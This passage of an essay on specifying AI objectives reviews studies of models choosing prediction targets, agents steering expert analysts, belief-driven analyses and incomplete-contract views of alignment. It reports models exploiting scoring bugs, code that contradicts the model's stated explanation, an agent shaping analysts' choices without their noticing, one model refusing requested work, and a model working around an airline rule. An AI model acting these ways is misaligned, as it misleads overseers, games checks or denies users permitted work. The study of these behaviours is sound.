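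The usual reply, made in Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) before these models existed, is that a system can understand what its makers meant and still not act on it unless they built it to do so. The models that METR found exploiting bugs in scoring code fit this description, since they could state that users would not want them to. The reply doesn't refute Barnett, who treats describing human values and getting a system to act on them as separate problems. But it does mean that a model's good answers about an aim are weak evidence of how it will act.

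Researchers can run a modest test of both claims by asking a model to build a predictor, then checking whether the code suits the purpose and whether it matches the model's explanation.

### Eleven models and three settings

Zhang and Coston ran this test in 2026 on 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six of them in August and five newer ones in September. Each request described a dataset, explained its columns, gave ten sample rows and asked for code. The datasets covered calls to a child-welfare hotline, patients in a care-management programme, and jobseekers who might receive training. All three settings had decision dependency, and the right target in each was E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an investigation, a care programme or training.

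Each prompt had seven versions, ranging from one with no hint to one that spelled out the target, the assumptions and the method. Each model answered each version 30 times on four datasets, two of which covered child welfare, for a total of 9,240 responses. Code passed if it trained only on people who had not received the intervention, or if it made one of two other corrections that give the same answer under the same assumptions. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades matched a human grader's on 104 of the 105 responses checked from the newer models.

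| Setting | Earlier models, no hint | Newer models, no hint | Earlier models, setting described | Newer models, setting described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The prompt for the last two columns described the setting in plain language, without naming the target or the method. When given the full specification, both groups of models passed at least 99% of the time.

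One model accounts for most of the newer models' success on child welfare. Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24 times out of 30 and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7 times, while the other three models together passed 3 times out of 90. Memory may also partly explain the high score on employment. Economists have used those job-training records for decades to study this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that their research was in the models' training data. Zhang and Coston renamed the columns and slightly changed the numbers, but some responses still named source datasets or related research.

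In 57% of the newer models' unhinted child-welfare responses, the explanation described the problem but the code did not address it, compared with 40% for healthcare and 14% for employment. The models may have been following the request literally rather than disregarding an aim they understood. The prompt asked for a predictive model "for re_referred", the column that recorded whether someone reported the child again, to inform future screening decisions. Code that predicted that column did what the user literally asked. In 63 of the 86 mismatched child-welfare responses, the model also warned that its code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. A cautious human contractor might do the same. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would still end up with the wrong predictor.

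The plain description included more of the answer than its name suggests. In the child-welfare version, it stated that investigated families might receive services, that screening might therefore have protective effects, and that past screening decisions could be used in training but not in deployment. Someone who can write that already understands the fault. The result shows that newer models almost always turn such a diagnosis into suitable code, while earlier ones did so only about half the time. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model would make the diagnosis for a user who had missed it.

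The 2% for healthcare is less alarming than it looks, because only about 0.9% of the patients had enrolled in the programme. If enrolment saved $5,000 a year per patient, it would lower the average recorded cost by $45. The error could be larger among the sickest patients, who are most likely to enrol. In the child-welfare data, workers had investigated about half of the cases, and an investigation cut the average risk of another report from 30% to 10%.

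A greater limitation is that the study did not test the choice of proxy. The outcome in the healthcare data was cost, so a response could pass by correctly predicting what patients would cost without the programme and still repeat the hospital algorithm's mistake. The researchers acknowledge this. Their results are therefore relevant to the second view's problem, but do not show whether a model would have told the hospital to stop predicting cost.

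When a prompt told the newer models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, they always did so, but only 21% of the responses named any assumption that the method depends on. A user might not learn, for example, that the predictions could be wrong if hotline workers had acted on information missing from the records.

Forty-four child-welfare responses declined to build the predictor, citing concerns about ranking individual children and families. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 43 of them and offered code for overall statistics instead, such as how often families came back after each kind of decision. Critics of predictive optimization would welcome this response, but none of the newer models refused.

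### Experts who adopt the agent's choice

Having a human expert choose the target could guard against a model's mistakes. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how independent such choices are. In this randomised trial, 50 causal inference practitioners worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4% and end it otherwise. But the board never said how to measure productivity, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

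*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices this left to the analysts. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms by either of two statistical methods. They could assess all members or only enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers. They then had to recommend either expanding the service or ending it.

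Any of these choices could decide the result. Suppose the service raises a farm's yield per hectare by 6% and its operating costs by 4%. The increase in yield per hectare meets the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only 1.9% (1.06/1.04), which does not. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not show which one the board meant.

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers didn't tell the analysts. The agent had instructions to argue honestly. Across the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report that they did so 92% of the time for the outcome measure, the choice closest to picking a target variable.

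In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so an organisation that asked them who had chosen the target would probably have got the wrong answer.

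The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its leans on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' decisions to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This exploratory analysis suggests that an agent can influence a decision by how it sets up the question, without persuading the analysts about the decision itself.

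Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible each time. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. However, the group without AI had 11 people, so 55% is about six analysts. These 11 had chosen not to use the agent and may have differed from the others in other ways.

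The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, the agent had been told to take a side, so the trial doesn't show how strongly an ordinary agent would push for one. Ordinary agents do have consistent preferences, though, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs without that instruction. If many organisations consult the same model, they could all adopt the same target without debating it, much as the healthcare industry settled on cost.

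Timing may explain part of the effect. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. The researchers suggest that agents should make the best case for each option or ask for the analyst's view first. An organisation could also require analysts to write down their preferred target before they open the software. The trial did not test any of these remedies.

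### Different conclusions from the same data

An agent's preferences can come from its user. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions that divide researchers, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Opposing agents received the same data and an instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

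Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views analysing the same data. Their results were almost identical in the first round but diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the final selection widened the gap. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, so stating the target precisely did not remove the effect.

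An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. One analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a company could produce a hundred defensible versions of a project and keep the one it liked. Miao and colleagues propose comparing each reported result with the range of results that other reasonable analyses would give. This comparison could expose an unusual choice of method, but not a poor target that every analyst shares.

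Agents' conclusions also depend on beliefs that nobody gave them. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic health records in which an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were identical except for the name of the exposure, which was alcohol, an unnamed "X" or COVID-19 vaccination. The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure was harmful when it was labeled alcohol, and least likely when it was labeled vaccination. Yang found that conclusions also followed the agents' existing beliefs in tasks about election fraud and military conflict.

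The health data included doctor visits and medication use recorded after the exposure, which made it easy for the agents to miss the harm. If an exposure makes people ill, it also sends them to the doctor, so comparing only people with the same number of visits hides part of the damage. Yang found that some agents chose different methods and treated the same evidence differently depending on the label. A variant that made the intended quantity and the timing of the visits clearer reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

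Relying on earlier knowledge is often sensible, as Yang acknowledges. A good doctor would want stronger evidence to believe that a vaccine causes throat cancer than to believe that alcohol does. Such knowledge might also lead a model to question whether medical bills measure need. But the model's earlier beliefs are not part of the user's request and may not appear in the finished report, so the user can't tell how much of the answer came from the data.

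### Stating a preference or showing it

The optimistic case assumes that people can tell a model what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared written instructions with examples of people's choices. They asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum or a chance of a larger one, and then to write instructions for an AI agent choosing on their behalf. The participants then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test two agents, one that had seen only the person's earlier choices and one that had seen only the instructions.

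Among the 267 people in the analysis, the agent that saw their past choices predicted 74% of their new choices, and the agent that read their written instructions predicted 71%. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. The first agent needed only two past choices to predict as well as the second.

Instructions written by an AI model that had faced the same task worked about as well as the choice data, so language itself was not the obstacle. This gives the optimists some support, because it suggests a model could help people put their preferences into words. But the participants were poor judges of which method suited them. About half communicated better through choices, a quarter through instructions and a quarter equally well through both, yet when they had to pick one of the two agents, they did not choose the better one significantly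 more often than chance.

The experiment judged both agents by the person's later choices, which gives showing an advantage over stating. If someone misunderstands probabilities and regularly picks a lottery they would regret, an agent that copies the mistake scores well. Social media feeds that rank posts by engagement have the same problem on a larger scale. Choices are a good guide when people would stand by them, which is more likely for a simple lottery than for an angry reply posted late at night.

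The participants also had to write their instructions in one attempt, and the agent could not ask them questions. A model that could ask "would you give up $5 on average to avoid any chance of getting nothing?" might have learned more. Ellis and Huang did not test such a conversation, although the ability to hold one is among the main advantages of language models over older systems.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

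Another view is that no stated objective can cover everything, however well a model understands it. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), which compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists have long accepted that contracts leave gaps, because the parties can't foresee every situation, it costs too much to write down all those they can foresee, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about.

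Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its objective doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round it. The contract is just as incomplete as the robot's objective, but the worker also considers laws, customs and the employer's likely reaction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a way to draw on the same outside norms, and that designers should expect to revise objectives instead of trying to perfect them in advance.

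Economists also suggest ways to handle incomplete contracts besides writing longer ones. The parties can agree on who will decide when something unexpected happens. They can also avoid tying too much pay to whatever is easy to measure, since a teacher whose salary depends on test scores may neglect everything else. Both suggestions apply to the content feed in the previous section, whose designers could measure revenue but not well-being.

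Ellis and Huang give a simple example of a gap in an instruction. A traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. A better model would probably infer that the traveller wants to avoid this. The comparison with contracts matters more where nobody has settled what the model should do. A model can't infer what a university's financial aid is for if the university's own staff disagree, and a customer's wishes don't determine what an agent owes to the airline.

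Claude Opus 4.5 met a problem of the second kind in a test of customer-service agents, in which an airline did not allow changes to its cheapest tickets. When Anthropic released the model in 2025, it explained that the model had got around this rule by upgrading the customer's cabin and then changing the flight. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the model failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. The airline might see this workaround as a loophole or as a legitimate extra sale. Its policy did not specify which, and understanding the customer better would not have settled the question.

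The same guide recommends writing test tasks for which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that two engineers can read the same specification differently. An organisation could test its own objectives in a similar way, by asking several people to judge the same unusual cases. If they disagree, the objective has a gap that someone with authority needs to fill.

Some developers now write general codes of conduct to cover these gaps. Microsoft published a draft for its own models in September 2026, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control ahead of completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if the only way to finish is to work around a rule. This is like a default clause in a contract that returns the decision to a person when the instructions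 don't cover a case.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence of how well it works. The airline test shows one likely difficulty, because a model would first have to decide whether upgrading the ticket counts as working around a rule. A rule of this kind would not have helped with the hospital algorithm either, because predicting next year's bills broke no rule and the system never had to choose between failing and cheating. To catch a wrong target, a code would have to require models to raise doubts about the task itself, as the newer models in Zhang and Coston's study did in most of their child-welfare responses when given no hint.

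Returning decisions to people also relies on them judging for themselves. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had the final say on every decision but usually adopted the agent's choice. If people get their view of an objective from the system they are supposed to correct, their right to intervene protects them less than it appears to.

### Evidence that would separate the three positions

A fairer test of the optimistic position would give models a project's purpose and records without naming the outcome to predict. The records would contain several candidates, such as total cost, avoidable cost and laboratory results, and independent experts would already have judged which were valid. The cases would have to come from unpublished projects, so that the answers were not in the models' training data. If newer models chose valid targets increasingly often without hints, and produced clarifying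 questions when the purpose was unclear, that would be good evidence that the specification problem is shrinking.

The same experiment could test the claim that a model can understand an aim without pursuing it. Researchers would ask each model to state the right target before it wrote any code, then check which target it used. Zhang and Coston's mismatches can't settle the question because their prompt specified a column to predict. The evidence would be much stronger if a model was free to choose its target, described the right one and then built a predictor for an easier one. Researchers could also reward accuracy during training and see whether such mismatches became more common.

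Testing the comparison with contracts would take longer, because the problems it predicts would emerge as circumstances change. An organisation could run two copies of a system, one with a fixed objective and one with an objective that people revise every few months, and compare them on an outcome that neither was trained to improve. If the benefit of revision disappeared as models improved, that would support the optimists' view that better understanding can replace correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that the gaps lie in the instructions would gain support if revision still helped models that understood and followed their original instructions well. The people making the revisions would have to record their own judgments before seeing the system's advice, or the experiment might only measure how well the system had persuaded them.
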